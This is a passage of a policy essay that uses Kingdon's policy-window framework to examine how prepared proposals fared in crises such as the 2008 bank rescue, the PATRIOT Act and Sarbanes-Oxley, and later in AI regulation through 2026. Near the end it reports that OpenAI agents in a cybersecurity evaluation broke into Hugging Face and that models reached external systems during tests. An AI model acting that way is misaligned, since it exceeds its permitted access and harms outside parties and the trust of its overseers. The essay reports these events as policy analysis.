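| Politics stream | A minister or influential legislator supports the proposal and is willing to seek a majority for it |
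| Policy window | Policymakers believe that a problem threatens their re-election, or the government, parliament or national mood changes |
| Policy entrepreneur | Somebody invests time, energy, reputation or money in moving the issue up the agenda |
| Coupling | No agreed measure yet |

This is an improvement because a researcher who follows it can find that a stream was not ready, which was nearly impossible when everybody chose their own definitions. The hypothesis is still only about what is "more likely", so a single contrary case can't refute it. It also concerns only the agenda, so even strong confirmation would not show that prepared proposals become law more often.

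The measure for the policy stream has two weaknesses for studying preparation. The stream counts as ready once it has one acceptable proposal, so researchers can't use the measure to test whether a detailed bill does better than a rough design. A proposal must also appeal to decision-makers before it counts, which repeats the circularity in Kingdon's criteria. A better test would score how developed a proposal was separately from how much politicians wanted it.

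Shephard and colleagues, who struggled to fit Kingdon's concepts to their Oxfam cases, suggest that "operationalising" the framework mechanically may be less helpful than using its metaphors to tell a coherent story across varied cases. This is a fair point about communication, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a campaign should spend its money on drafting.

After a discussion among specialists in Dublin in 2024, the organisers of the 2025 panel called for standard definitions, tests of existing hypotheses and more quantitative work to complement small numbers of case studies. They also wanted the lessons to be more useful to practitioners. Several of the panel's papers still study single cases, including waste policy in New Zealand and food labelling in Israel.

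One of these single cases bears directly on ready-made proposals. Elif Gezer examined why Luxembourg set up public schools that teach the European Curriculum, using 181 documents and interviews with 16 people involved. Almost half the population often does not speak the country's official languages at home, and many pupils were struggling in the ordinary schools. Her interviewees said policymakers chose the European Curriculum partly because it was already well known in Luxembourg and partly because it offered flexible multilingual teaching. This account, from people close to the decision, is what Kingdon would have expected. But officials might have commissioned a new curriculum if no suitable one had existed, and interviews about the option they chose can't establish how long that would have taken or whether the window would still have been open.

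## Crises and elections in which a prepared proposal was used

The evidence from Luxembourg is mostly people's memories of a decision. The evidence for crisis laws is often better, because anyone can compare a surviving earlier draft with what the legislature passed.

### The bank rescue of 2008

gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post about preparing for AI crises, writes that the American bank rescue of 2008 was built largely around a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. This confuses two documents. The Treasury wrote a memo of options in the spring and a three-page bill in September, and they differed in ways that turned out to matter.

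The memo followed the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008. Two Treasury officials, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote down what the government could do if things got much worse. They named the plan "Break the Glass", after the glass over a fire alarm. According to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, they and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson took it to Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, in April. Swagel (2009), in *The Financial Crisis*, recalls more than a dozen versions and four options:

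- buying banks' bad mortgage assets
- insuring those assets
- buying stakes in the banks themselves, which would give them more capital to absorb losses
- refinancing risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee.

Swagel and Kashkari had in mind a fund of $500 billion. All four options needed a new law, but the Treasury did not ask for one. Swagel could not imagine Congress creating such a fund while the economy was still growing. *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018) describes another worry at the Treasury, that asking for emergency powers and being refused might bring on the collapse officials feared. Congress therefore got none of the softening up that Kingdon thought so important.

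Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposal to Allow Treasury to Buy Mortgage-Related Assets to Address Financial Instability* (2008) also dates the bill to that weekend. The Treasury Department's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) would have let the secretary buy up to $700 billion of these assets on terms he chose, without court review. Buying assets was the memo's first option, and Paulson preferred it because he disliked anything that resembled nationalising banks.

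The House rejected a longer version on 29 September and passed an amended one on 3 October. The amended version kept the three-page proposal's $700 billion and its power to buy assets, but dropped its ban on court review. Congress also added a special inspector general and an oversight panel, and released the money in instalments.

The most important addition was a clause that let the Treasury buy "any other financial instrument" if the secretary, after consulting the Fed chairman, judged this necessary for financial stability. The Treasury had more than 20,000 mortgage-backed securities to price, and its advisers did not expect even small test auctions before December. Jester, his colleagues and their counterparts at other agencies instead designed a programme that used the clause to buy shares in banks, and presented it to the banks ten days after the law passed.

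Swagel maintains that the three-page bill already allowed this, because a mortgage lender's shares are related to mortgages. But the bill covered only instruments issued on or before 17 September 2008, so it excluded the new shares a bank would issue to raise capital.

The Congressional Budget Office (2024) made the final count of how the Treasury used the money:

| Use | Billions of dollars paid out |
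|---|---|
| Main programme for buying shares in banks | 205 |
| Carmakers | 80 |
| The insurer AIG | 68 |
| Extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America | 40 |
| Help for homeowners | 31 |
| Investment partnerships to revive markets for securities | 19 |
| All uses, including small programmes | 444 |

The partnerships, the closest thing to Paulson's original plan, received about 4 percent of the money. The government's net cost was $31 billion, near the low end of what it had expected.

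The option that had the most effect was in the April memo, but the September bill did not contain it in a usable form. The memo probably helped by getting officials to compare the options months before they had to choose. It was not a finished programme, and officials still had to settle the size of the investments, the dividend and the type of share in those ten days.

Other Treasury proposals from before the crash were also used later. In 2006 Paulson failed to persuade Congress to strengthen the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant government-backed mortgage companies. Congress gave the regulator new powers on 30 July 2008, as both companies weakened, and the regulator took control of them on 7 September. Swagel also traces the Obama administration's March 2009 plan to prevent foreclosures to a Treasury proposal of October 2007, which was taken up only after both the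 crisis and the 2008 election.

Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt, the top lawyers at the Fed, the New York Fed and the Treasury, wanted more than drafts. *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response* (2018) argues that emergency powers added during a crisis typically come too late. Until October 2008, the government could help a failing firm that was not a bank only through a secured loan from the Fed. Earlier powers would probably have been cheaper, but Swagel's account explains why a legislature seldom grants them in time. After the crisis, Congress also took some of these powers away, including the Fed's power to make an emergency loan to a single failing firm.

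### Reporting cyber attacks

The second case began with a commission that Congress had set up. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020), chaired by Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, published its report in March 2020. One of its recommendations was a national law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure, such as pipelines and power grids, to tell the government when they are hacked. The commission also turned its recommendations into draft bills.

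Nine months after the report, the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence had entered government networks through a routine software update. In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the East Coast. The bill's House sponsors cited both attacks in a fact sheet from the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, but SC Media reported that the requirement was missing from that year's defence bill. The conflict between Russia and Ukraine then gave it momentum, according to Industrial Cyber's *Cyber incident reporting bill passes in the US House*, and it became law on 15 March 2022 as part of a government spending bill.

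The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's draft and the *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022* have the same core but differ in the details. In the table, CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency that receives the incident reports.

| | Commission's draft | Law of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | The company learns that an incident may have happened | The company reasonably believes that one has happened |
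| Ransom payments | No separate deadline | Report within 24 hours |
| Reports already made to another agency | Do not count | Can count, if they are similar and the agencies have an agreement |
| Who has to report | Companies that the government has designated and notified | Companies that fit a definition CISA writes |

Starting the clock later and allowing for other reports both made the duty lighter. Inside Cybersecurity called the requirement a key recommendation of the commission and quoted a representative of retailers who was pleased that lawmakers had listened to industry. The 24-hour deadline for reporting ransom payments made the law stricter than the draft and seems to be a response to the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which had paid its attackers.

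Companies have not yet had to report under the law. Sidley's *Congress Passes Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022* (2022) explains that the requirements take effect only through a final rule, which CISA had to issue within about three and a half years. CISA missed that deadline. In July 2026, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported a new target of September, but on 10 November the rule was still awaiting White House review, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). The commission's preparation helped produce a law, but the law left the hardest questions, such as who has to report what, to CISA.

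The commission's wider record is also weaker than its reputation. FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025), by the commission's own successor body, counts 35 percent of the 82 original recommendations as fully implemented, down from 48 percent a year before, and another 34 percent as nearing implementation. gabsherm writes that the government implemented roughly 80 percent within five years, but that figure probably includes recommendations that were only nearing completion. HSToday's *U.S. Cybersecurity Progress Stalls* (2025) adds that nearly a quarter of the completed recommendations were no longer counted as complete. A government can adopt a proposal during a policy window and later cut the staff or money it depends on.

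### Surveillance powers and the PATRIOT Act

The Justice Department sent Congress its draft of what became the PATRIOT Act on 19 September 2001, eight days after the attacks on New York and Washington. President Bush signed the law on 26 October. The department could draft such a long bill so quickly partly because several of its provisions had been requested before the attacks.

Since 1986, investigators had been able to get a court order for a device that recorded the numbers a telephone dialled, with much less evidence than they needed to listen to the calls. In July 2000 the Clinton administration proposed extending these orders to email and other internet traffic, and making a single order valid across the country. Congress did not pass the proposal. On 13 September 2001 the Senate attached a version of it to a spending bill after a short debate, and section 216 of the Patriot Act later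 made both changes.

In 2000 the House Judiciary Committee had approved a bill that would have required investigators to give a judge specific facts before getting such an order. The PATRIOT Act left out this safeguard and kept the old rule, under which an official only has to certify that the information is relevant. A crisis can therefore help advocates both pass their proposal and avoid concessions that critics had won earlier.

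The Act's section on foreign shell banks, which have no physical office anywhere, closely followed a money-laundering bill that Senator Carl Levin had introduced in August 2001. Other requests were new, or at least went further than earlier ones, such as the Justice Department's request to detain noncitizens suspected of terrorism indefinitely without charge. Congress limited this detention to seven days and set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005.

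Section 216 may have changed little in practice. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in a 2003 article that investigators had already been applying for these orders for internet traffic and that judges had mostly granted them. If so, the department used the crisis partly to give an existing practice a clearer legal basis.

The old drafts influenced what the law contained, but a law would probably have passed without them. The Senate passed the Act by 98 votes to one, and it would have passed nearly any surveillance bill the administration sent at the time. Justice Department lawyers had asked for some of the Act's powers under presidents of both parties, much as the supporters of emissions trading kept finding new uses for their permits.

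### A safety agency for loans

In the summer of 2007, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, published *Unsafe at Any Rate*. She pointed out that federal safety rules kept dangerous toasters out of the shops, while a family could easily take out a mortgage that carried a high chance of losing them their home. She proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission to check consumer loans roughly as an existing commission checked household goods. The article outlined the new commission's design but included no legal text.

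The financial crisis gave Elizabeth Warren a problem to attach her proposed consumer finance commission to and a place to argue for it. In late 2008 she became chair of the panel Congress created to oversee the bank rescue. In March 2009, Senator Richard Durbin and Representative Bill Delahunt introduced bills for a commission like hers. That June the Treasury included a similar agency in its plan for financial reform, and officials under Michael Barr, another law professor, wrote their own text. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, on 21 July 2010.

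Congress kept Warren's central idea of one agency, with consumer protection as its main job, that would write rules for loans from banks and other lenders. But it gave the bureau a single director instead of a commission, housed it inside the Federal Reserve, and exempted most car dealers. The House dropped a Treasury plan to make lenders offer simple, standard versions of their products.

This case fits Kingdon's theory best of the crisis cases here, because the idea came from outside government, had a persistent advocate and changed as others took it up. It also shows, as Norway's oil fund did on a smaller scale, that a fairly rough design can be enough when a policy window stays open for almost two years.

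### Two handbooks for a new president

Unlike the failure of Lehman Brothers, the 1980 presidential election had a date known in advance. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, started work on *Mandate for Leadership* in 1979 and gave it to Ronald Reagan's transition team in November 1980. The version published in 1981 ran to about 1,100 pages and contained some 2,000 recommendations. Reagan had copies handed out to his cabinet.

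Heritage later said that the administration had implemented or initiated about 60 percent of the recommendations by the end of its first year. Heritage was assessing its own proposals, and "initiated" could include a draft rule that was never adopted. Nobody outside Heritage seems to have checked the whole list.

Its successor, *Mandate for Leadership: The Conservative Promise*, has had more outside scrutiny. Heritage published it in April 2023, nineteen months before the election, as part of Project 2025, which also recruited and trained people for jobs in the next administration. Donald Trump said during the campaign that he knew nothing about the project. After he took office, CNN compared the 53 executive orders and other actions of his first week with the book and found that 36 resembled its proposals. Volunteers who divided the book into just over 300 objectives counted roughly half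 as done by about the end of his first year.

These counts measure agreement rather than influence. In October 2020, Trump signed an order making it easier to dismiss civil servants in policy jobs. Joe Biden revoked it, the book recommended restoring it, and Trump did so on his first day back in office in 2025. A tracker counts this as a success for the book, though it was already Trump's own policy. The same problem applies to the 1981 volume, since Reagan campaigned for large income tax cuts before he saw it.

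Appointments may be the best sign of Project 2025's influence. Russell Vought, who wrote its 2023 chapter on the president's own office, became budget director, with the power to carry out much of what he had recommended. CNN had found that at least 140 people from Trump's first administration were involved in the project, so it was only partly an outsiders' plan.

Most of the early actions that matched the book's proposals were also ones a president can take alone. The book called for closing the Department of Education, and in March 2025 Trump ordered his officials to start on it, but only Congress can abolish a department. A handbook for a new president mostly avoids the decision window in which the Waxman-Markey climate bill failed, but the next president can reverse the resulting actions just as easily.

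### Insiders and outsiders

gabsherm notes that the bank rescue, the cyber law and the PATRIOT Act all came out of relationships within government. Adding Warren's agency allows a rough comparison of how long each step took.

| Earlier proposal | Written by | From proposal to event | From event to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue memo | Treasury officials | 5 months | 18 days |
| Internet surveillance orders | Clinton administration | 14 months | 45 days |
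| Cyber incident reporting | A commission led by members of Congress | 9 months | 15 months |
| Consumer finance agency | A law professor | About 15 months | 22 months |

The starting point in the table is the failure of Lehman Brothers for both financial cases and the disclosure of the SolarWinds hack for the cyber law.

The two fast laws may have passed sooner because of what they did, rather than because insiders proposed them. They gave the executive powers that it said it needed immediately, while the two slow laws imposed rules on companies, which had the time and money to lobby for changes. An outsider's proposal for emergency powers might also have passed quickly, and the consumer agency took about thirteen months to become law even after the Treasury had put it in its own plan.

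Insiders have one clear advantage, which is that they are present when the plan changes. Jester and colleagues doubted the plan to buy mortgage assets from the start and wanted the law to allow alternatives. An outside group that had spent 2008 promoting a bill to buy those assets would have got its bill, but the Treasury would then have done something different.

Outsiders can propose ideas that a department would not. For example, the existing bank regulators already had some power to protect borrowers, and few of them were asking Congress to transfer it to a new agency. But in each case where an outsider's idea succeeded, an official rewrote it or its author took a government job. Studies of copied model bills suggest that legislatures with few staff are the most likely to use outsiders' finished text, and Congress and the federal departments have large staffs.

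### When old proposals make bad law

The discussion so far assumes that a prepared proposal is worth adopting, which the Yale law professor Roberta Romano disputed in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005).

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after an accounting scandal. Congress was already working on a response when the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to an even larger fraud in June 2002. Within five weeks of that admission, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate.

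Romano examined four of the Act's rules for companies, which require fully independent audit committees, restrict what other services a company can buy from its auditor, ban most loans to executives, and make chief executives certify the accounts. In her view, these were mostly old proposals that policy entrepreneurs attached to the scandal, and Congress adopted them without looking at existing research. Her best example is the restriction on auditors' other services. The Securities and Exchange Commission had proposed tight limits in 2000 but settled for weaker ones after accountants opposed them. Romano counted 25 studies of whether selling such services makes audits worse. By her reading, 19 of them suggested that Congress was banning something that wasn't a problem.

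She wanted to let companies and their shareholders decide whether to follow these rules. She later argued that financial laws passed in a crisis should expire unless Congress renews them.

In Kingdon's policy stream, years of criticism among specialists are supposed to remove weak ideas. If Romano is right, that did not happen here. An idea can also survive for years because it has loyal supporters, then pass in a crisis because nobody has time to reopen the argument.

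Robert Prentice and David Spence replied in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance: How Wise Is the Received Wisdom?* (2007) that Congress had held extensive hearings and could draw on years of earlier debate, so the process was far less careless than Romano implied. They also thought that a fuller reading of the research, including newer studies, gave the main provisions reasonable support. Both sides agree that many of the ideas were old, but Romano regards them as leftovers, while Prentice and Spence regard them as proposals that experts had already discussed at length.

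In *The Goals and Promise of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2007), John Coates thought the debate over the law focused on the wrong parts. He considered the most important part to be a new public board to inspect auditors, who had until then largely policed themselves. He accepted that the costs were substantial, especially for small companies, and that the benefits were harder to measure. When he and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed the research again in 2014, they found that costs had fallen and financial reporting seemed to have improved, but nobody could say with confidence how much of this the Act had caused.

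Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act got little attention in 2002 but became the law's most expensive surprise. It requires managers to assess their company's internal financial controls and auditors to check the assessment. This proposal was also ready-made, since Congress had imposed a similar requirement on large banks in 1991. The Securities and Exchange Commission expected it to cost an average company about $91,000 a year. In a 2005 survey, large companies put their first-year cost at more than $4 million. Banks already had inspectors and elaborate controls, so their experience was a poor guide to how the requirement would affect other companies.

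Romano's criticism seems strongest as a point about evidence. Sarbanes-Oxley shows that a crisis can let a poorly supported proposal pass when it would normally fail. It doesn't prove that old proposals are worse than new ones, since a rule invented in July 2002 would have had even less research behind it. Expiry dates may help less than she hoped, since Congress made 14 of the PATRIOT Act's 16 temporary surveillance provisions permanent when they came up for renewal.

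### A ready bill that failed, and a law with no draft

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Two days later Senator Dianne Feinstein said she had prepared a bill to ban assault weapons. She had written the federal ban of 1994, which lapsed in 2004, so the policy already had a full legal text and ten years of experience. The president, who had just won re-election, also supported it. Feinstein introduced the bill on 24 January 2013, and the Senate rejected it on 17 April by 60 votes to 40. A milder proposal to extend background checks won 54 votes the same day, short of the 60 it needed.

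It is hard to think of a better-prepared proposal. The problem was opposition from people whose views were known long before the shooting. More preparation could have helped only if it had changed some of their votes.

By contrast, Congress created a fund for victims of the September 2001 attacks without hearings or any similar proposal already in circulation. Airlines faced lawsuits that could have bankrupted them, and on 21 September Congress passed a law to rescue them. Late in the negotiations, members added the fund, which would compensate the injured and the families of the dead if they gave up the right to sue. Bush signed the law on 22 September, more than a month before he signed the PATRIOT Act.

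The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund worked surprisingly well. It paid out about $7 billion, and the families of 97 percent of those killed took part. But Congress wrote the law quickly by leaving most of the design to one person. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the fund, had to put a dollar value on each life, and the law gave him only general principles and no budget limit. He later advised against using the fund as a model.

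The fund had some precedent, because American courts had long experience of calculating damages for a death. Chatham House, in an analysis of three past crises, argues that crises speed up the use of existing legal powers and institutions but rarely create new ones. Its example of failure is Covid-19, which killed millions and led to little binding international cooperation, partly because the World Health Organization had no enforcement power. Chatham House chose its cases to illustrate different kinds of response, so they can't establish a general rule. Still, governments can improvise a payment more easily than they can improvise an institution. Congress could pay the victims' families because it already had money, courts and a capable lawyer, and it needed nobody else's agreement.

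### What the cases can prove

Except for Sandy Hook, we know about all the national cases here because something passed. The Treasury must have other emergency memos that nobody has read since they were written, and most think tanks' plans for new presidents were never tracked to see what was adopted. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often preparation works.

These cases are more useful for ruling claims out. After Sandy Hook, a complete bill with a famous sponsor failed even though the window was open, and Congress created the compensation fund without a prepared proposal. Anyone who agrees with gabsherm that the content of policy in a crisis comes "almost entirely" from proposals already written has to explain the fund and the change of plan in the bank rescue.

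Comparing texts can establish more, but a match can have other explanations. The cyber law has the same 72-hour deadline as the commission's draft, but European data protection law had used a 72-hour deadline since 2018, so Congress could have arrived at the number without the commission. The link is convincing mainly because some of the same people worked on both texts and said where the idea came from. A shared detail that a new drafter would have been unlikely to choose would be much better evidence than the deadline.

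It is even harder to know what would have happened without the draft. Without one for the PATRIOT Act, Congress would likely have passed a similarly severe law with somewhat different contents. The Treasury would probably have bought shares in banks anyway, though perhaps some days later, when even a short delay was harmful. The British government announced on 8 October 2008 that it would buy shares in its banks. Without Warren's article, Congress would still have passed a large financial reform, but it could easily have left consumer protection with the existing regulators. Of these proposals, Warren's most plausibly changed what the government did, and it was the least finished when the crisis began.

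## AI policy windows opened by events, from ChatGPT to the 2026 agent break-ins

Elizabeth Warren had at least outlined her consumer agency before the financial crisis gave her a chance to promote it. US policymakers had less prepared for advanced AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, on 30 November 2022. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) cites an estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The release drew attention without doing obvious harm, so it falls outside Birkland's definition of a focusing event.

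### What Washington had ready

The federal government had published a great deal about AI, most of it general. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, used Kingdon's framework to study 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the government had listed as key to its AI strategy. He labelled paragraphs across about 2,300 pages by the problems, remedies and events they mentioned, and recorded whether they treated AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or competition between countries.

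| Way of presenting AI | Documents that used it | Documents in which it came up most |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

Nearly every document mentioned ethics, often in the introduction or mission statement, but the later pages covered it much less. Just over half of the remedies involved cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, or training for workers. The documents also contained little about harm. About 96 percent of the events they cited were technical advances, military competition and the like, and the well-known warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared.

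Schiff explains this partly with Kingdon's criteria for the survival of a proposal. Officials often did not know how to turn an ethical aim into a workable rule. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported broad agreement that AI standards should reflect ethical concerns, but added that "it is not clear how that should be done". Some remedies also conflicted with prevailing values. Many documents called for retraining workers, but almost none called for redistributive taxes. Schiff also argues that each agency interpreted its instructions to fit its existing job. The road safety agency, for example, could deal with crashes of self-driving cars but had no way to deal with inequality.

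Schiff did all the coding himself, and his documents come almost entirely from the executive branch, so they leave out bills and lobbying. He acknowledges that unskilled advocates or stronger opposing interests could have produced the same pattern. Still, his account fits the situation in 2022, when no major bill in Congress dealt with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The closest thing to a prepared policy was a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, which Congress had ordered from NIST in a January 2021 law. NIST had circulated two drafts by the time ChatGPT came out and published the final version two months later.

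### A European law already under negotiation

The European Union had a bill, the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. Its rules depended on what people used an AI system for, so a system for screening job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter would face none. This left a gap for general-purpose models, which can serve thousands of purposes.

Accounts differ on how much ChatGPT changed the Act. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) says the chatbot surprised European policymakers and led to significant changes. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, calls this account incomplete. His employer, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, had pointed out the gap in August 2021, as had others. That November, Slovenia, which then chaired the meetings of member states,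 suggested that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. France took this further in 2022, and by the end of the year the member states had agreed that providers of such systems should have some duties.

Uuk's organisation lobbied for these rules, so he has reason to stress how early people saw the need for them. But his dates are easy to check, and they don't really contradict the other account. When ChatGPT appeared, negotiators had a place in the text for general-purpose AI and an agreement in principle, but the more demanding parts came later. Gstrein and his co-authors describe the European Parliament's version of June 2023 as the first to take full account of the new systems.

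Despite the existing draft, France, Germany, Italy and Spain challenged Parliament's approach that autumn. France had wanted separate treatment of these models in 2022, but by late 2023 it had a promising AI company of its own, Mistral. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. All providers would have to document their models, and providers of the most capable ones would also have to test them for dangers, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack.

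The head start probably saved a lot of time. The Commission's proposal took almost 32 months to reach a deal. At the same speed, a law proposed the month after ChatGPT's release would have reached a deal in about August 2025, not counting the time needed to write the proposal.

### The first window in the United States

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report their safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any known model had used. It also gave NIST and other agencies many tasks. Most of the text was new, but it relied on existing legal power and agencies, so the administration could act without Congress.

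A later president can revoke an executive order, and Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

Britain and the United States each announced a government AI safety institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. Neither country needed a new law to create one. The American institute continued after the executive order ended, but in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its mission more toward competitiveness.

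In the autumn of 2023, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues from both parties held nine closed forums with company executives, researchers and campaigners. The roadmap they published in May 2024 recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on civilian AI research and development, but on the risks of frontier models it mostly encouraged committees to work out a response. Schiff found the same imbalance in the older federal documents, which had detailed plans for promoting AI and looser ones for controlling it. Congress passed no broad AI safety law in 2024.

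### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California had a detailed bill sooner. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and it reached Governor Gavin Newsom's desk that summer. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, reproduced in full in thezvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that this could give people a "false sense of security", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

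Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend how the state should regulate frontier AI. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly criticised SB 1047. Wiener introduced a successor bill, SB 53, while the group was still working. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* reports that Wiener promised to follow the group's work closely. The final report came out in June 2025, Wiener added transparency requirements the next month, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

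| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, at a cost above $100 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required, with yearly outside audits | Required and public, with no outside audit |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
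| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls SB 53 a pared-back successor to SB 1047, which seems fair. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations came from Biden's order, which was no longer in force when California adopted the number. Lawmakers would be unlikely to arrive at that number independently, so it is better evidence of borrowing than the 72-hour deadline in the cyber law.

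The threshold also casts doubt on Newsom's stated reason for his veto, the earlier bill's focus on the largest models, because SB 53 has the same focus. He was probably swayed more by SB 53's lighter duties, the weaker opposition from companies, and the fact that the bill followed advice he had requested. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presents the law as a response to the experts' recommendations.

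California's governor, rather than a disaster or sensational product, created the opportunity for SB 53. Howlett would call this a discretionary political window. Norway took a similar route with its oil fund, but California already had a complete bill that Wiener could cut down.

### Was the first window too small?

After the veto and before SB 53, the AI policy specialist Anton Leicht judged the window "too small for the ambitions thrown at it" in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024). He saw a failed bill in California, an executive order in danger and a European law that was unpopular in the countries that mattered most for AI. Britain was the exception, because the new Labour government had mostly kept its predecessor's commitments.

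Leicht thought that advocates had asked for rules on dangers that had barely appeared. Companies would bear the costs of such rules immediately, while the public would see no benefit for years. Dire warnings could also backfire on advocates. Some officials had left meetings on AI and biological weapons expecting the danger sooner than the evidence supported, and advocates lost credibility when later studies found that current models gave limited help. The fight over SB 1047 had also united opponents who stayed opposed even after large concessions and would organise faster the next time.

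He would have put the effort into the safety institutes, which had gained expertise and respect with little political backlash. A proposal for binding rules could have waited until the risks were easier to see.

The best reply to Leicht is that California had a frontier AI law ten months after his article, and it came directly out of the bill he had counted as a failure. New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. A failed bill can be part of softening up, as John Dingell's health insurance bills were. The institutes were also less safe than Leicht had hoped, at least in the United States, though he had warned that they needed a firmer legal basis.

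But Leicht's test was whether advocates had improved the chances of comprehensive safety legislation by about 2028, and SB 53 is far from comprehensive. He was also right about the executive order. He conceded that his argument would be weaker if dangerous abilities arrived in sudden jumps, because there might be no warning to wait for. He added that anyone who believed this was the only chance should have pushed harder. So the disagreement is largely about whether a better window would come.

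### The executive branch moves first in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released its new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend.

At the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, reported that OpenAI agreed within days to comply. The idea predated Mythos, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both agreed in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test new models before release.

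The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare that October called the result a licensing system in practice. Officials could act within days because the export powers already existed. But outsiders could see little of how the system worked, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

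### The July break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

The break-in fits most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that much greater harm was possible. It also might have been prevented or stopped if the government had tested the agents, if outside auditors had checked OpenAI's safeguards, or if someone had been able to switch the agents off. Politicians soon promoted all three remedies.

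It is less clear that the break-in opened the window in Congress, where the rush of activity came in September. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a report that a bipartisan Senate effort was largely a response to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, links several new efforts to public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress's summer break may explain part of the delay. I think the incidents made the employees' warnings easier to believe and the warnings then brought the incidents more publicity, so no single event deserves all the credit.

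### OpenAI asks for binding rules

On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs used Kingdon's term in a published appeal to Congress, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane asked for mandatory national rules before Congress adjourned. The rules would include common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports, and would apply only to the few companies developing the most capable systems.

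According to Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026), the appeal came a week after the company released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model until then. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, linked the wider calls for regulation to incidents in which models had reached external systems during tests. Lehane himself stressed the jump in capabilities, but he also asked that companies be required to notify any organisation whose security their models bypass, which seems clearly to be a response to cases like Hugging Face.

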